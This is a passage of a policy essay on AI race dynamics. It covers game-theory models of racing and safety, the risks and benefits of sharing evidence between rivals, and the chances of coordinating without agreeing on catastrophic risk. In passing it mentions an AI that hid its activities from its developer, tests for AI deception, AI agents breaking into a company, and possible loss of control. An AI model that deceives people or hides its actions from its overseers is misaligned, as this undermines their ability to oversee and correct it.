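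So if states came to take the danger more seriously, trust between them might become enough to stop the race. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so they have a reason to favor this result. But readers can judge for themselves the assumption on which they differ from Tan, who takes it as given that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate. Anthropic's short delay of its next model shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but not that it would accept a large loss to do so.

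If firms are willing to stop when their rivals do, they need to know what their rivals are doing more than they need further evidence of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms know exactly how dangerous each further step is, and each finds out after a delay if the other has stopped. With no delay, a firm can stop once the danger is high enough, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. With a very long delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger, so both may race until disaster strikes.

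Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If it takes more than 2.3 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped, both can still stop at an agreed time. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will quickly follow. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that a disaster would probably happen within a single period of racing.

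### When learning about a rival raises the danger

Test results about a model's dangers often also reveal how far ahead of rivals its developer is. One example is a report that a new model can find security holes that others miss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this kind of knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random from a range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity." At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and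 at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the probability of disaster for two teams when each chooses the best safety level given what it expects the other to do.

| Conditions | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

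Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor each other's, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. Once each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take risks. If teams also learn each other's capability, closely matched teams cut corners to get ahead, while a team with a comfortable lead can be more careful. The first effect is stronger in the top row and the second in the bottom row.

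The safest column isn't a realistic option, because AI companies can't forget what they know about themselves and can only choose how much to tell others. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

The team with the highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In their main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and telling both states each other's capabilities makes disaster more likely only when the measure of decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a state whose performance is 0.1 ahead has about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, openness is safer. They suggest that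 openness is more helpful early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, than near the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American officials learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing what it had. But learning that it was ahead evidently didn't make the United States stop, since it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

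People in experiments also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to make less safe choices in a game where risky moves sped up their progress but added to their own risk. Real AI developers would also be risking other people's lives, which might make them more or less careful.

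*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) is more encouraging about the effects of better information. It models a contest in which both sides risk disaster by refusing to give way. In this model, more accurate information makes peace more likely, even if only one side's information improves slightly. But higher stakes make peace less likely, because a side with more to gain holds out for longer. A test showing that an AI system is extraordinarily powerful could therefore help keep the peace by informing governments more accurately, but it could also make peace less likely by convincing them that they have more to gain than they had thought.

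None of this directly shows what happens when rivals share evidence of danger. In both technology-race models, the states or teams already know how their safety choices affect the chance of disaster, and learn only about capabilities. The closest result comes from an extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which races stay as safe or become safer when states consider a disaster worse. This suggests that evidence of danger could make racers more careful, even if it doesn't stop the race. It is compatible with Tan's result, which is about when states launch, not how much care they take.

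### Which causes of disagreement can sharing address?

Evidence-sharing works better against some causes of disagreement than others.

| Cause | What sharing evidence can do | What it can't do | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Give both sides the same results and incident reports | Show how AI systems that don't exist yet will behave | More tests, and access for outsiders |
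| Different priors | Move both estimates in the same direction, and bring them together after enough strong results | Close a large gap with one or two results | Independent tests repeated over several years |
| Different causal models | Show whose near-term predictions were wrong | Settle what an agreed fact implies about catastrophe | Tests on which the two sides predict different results |
| Distrust of the source | Let others check the original records or repeat the test | Make a summary convincing to people who doubt its author | Testers who have no stake in the result |
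| Identity and interest | Give leaders a public reason to change position | Remove the cost of breaking with a party or giving up a lead | Support from trusted allies, or a change in what people stand to gain |

Sharing evidence can by itself resolve only the disagreements that come from missing facts, which probably explain a fairly small part of the dispute over catastrophic AI risk. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, far fewer of the root disagreements were about facts than about causes and forecasts.

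Distrust is easier to reduce when states and firms share the means of checking a claim as well as the claim itself. A rival can repeat a test on any model it can download, such as DeepSeek's, but not on an unreleased one.

Interests are the hardest to change with evidence, because they may not involve any mistaken belief. A company that knows its next model is dangerous may still launch it if it expects a rival to launch a similar one a month later. The company would learn nothing new from more evidence of the danger.

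### Is it worth sharing anyway?

Sharing evidence can be useful even if it never persuades the firmest skeptics. Some governments are undecided about catastrophic risk, and one good test result might change what they do. When many countries have to split the cost of a measure, persuading several undecided governments may be easier than persuading one that is nearly certain there is no danger.

Regular exchanges also give officials and engineers someone to call when something goes wrong. The Pugwash conferences, for example, kept American and Soviet scientists in touch during the Cold War. People who work together can agree on what to measure. If two labs test for deception in different ways, nobody can tell from their results which model deceives people more often. A shared test would give them comparable results, though it wouldn't settle whether deception leads to catastrophe.

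Agreeing on a test in advance also makes later events harder to dismiss. Joshua Gans kept to such a commitment after the July 2026 attack. A government that had named a worrying result beforehand would find it awkward to call that result meaningless later.

Sharing knowledge can also sometimes lead to restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models pacts in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such pacts can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides are better off keeping them. But the leader in these pacts offers useful technology, which is a stronger inducement than evidence of danger.

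However, sharing evidence can waste time. An official who wants to avoid a decision can always ask for another report. Even the best crux in the 2023 project (a crux is a question whose answer could change people's estimates) would have closed very little of the gap in risk estimates, so governments that wait for their estimates to match could still be waiting when the danger arrives. They can also mistake exchanging reports for progress on safety.

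Sharing evidence can also expose capabilities. A detailed account of how AI agents broke into a company could help criminals repeat the attack and show rival developers which methods work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Information that helped such a laggard catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology.

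These drawbacks are more serious for some kinds of evidence than for others. Rivals learn little about building a better model from a report that an AI hid its activities from its developer, and much more from a description of how the developer trained it. In a joint essay for Asterisk, the opposing teams that wrote "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" said that safety incidents, evaluation results and the latest trends in AI's capabilities should all be made public quickly. They feared that secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination if AI suddenly improved. The results from Armstrong and colleagues give some reason to be more careful about sharing capability trends than the rest, at least when hostile rivals are close to each other and near the end of the race.

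### Acting together without agreeing

Two governments can support the same measure even if they estimate the risk differently. In the first example, where a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $120 million to the skeptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, and $20 billion to the concerned person, who puts it at 20%. They disagree only if the measure costs between those two amounts, such as $5 billion. Both would spend $100 million, and neither would spend $50 billion.

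This range depends on how bad people think a catastrophe would be. Someone who put the loss at $100 trillion would spend $5 billion at any credence above 0.05%, so even the median skeptic would pay. This helps explain why many skeptics in the 2023 project thought catastrophe was unlikely but still regarded a 1% risk as far too high to accept.

Many measures against catastrophe also protect against harms that both sides expect, such as the smaller AI disasters that LEAP's experts and superforecasters both considered likely by 2050. Better security at AI companies could be worth its cost for that reason alone. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify this way, because it would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers. The probability of catastrophe therefore matters most in deciding on measures like a long halt, which is the first choice of some people who worry about catastrophe.

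RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that to realize AI's benefits, people must be able to live alongside AI while keeping a meaningful say over their lives, and rival powers must keep the world stable enough to make this possible. Officials could adopt both as aims of national strategy without agreeing on P(doom). Someone who considers extinction very unlikely might still fear a US-China war over AI.

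Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University, introduced a Chinese translation of the RAND paper in a note of the same title. Yuan highlights the paper's claim that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed." Neither government seems likely to object to that claim.

Governments that want to protect their country's self-determination can do so in opposite ways. Tan assumes that the country that comes second in the AI race will lose its sovereignty. An official who believes this could choose to race, while one who thinks people might lose control of AI altogether could slow down to protect the same thing. The two officials would disagree about whether the rival country or the technology is the greater threat.
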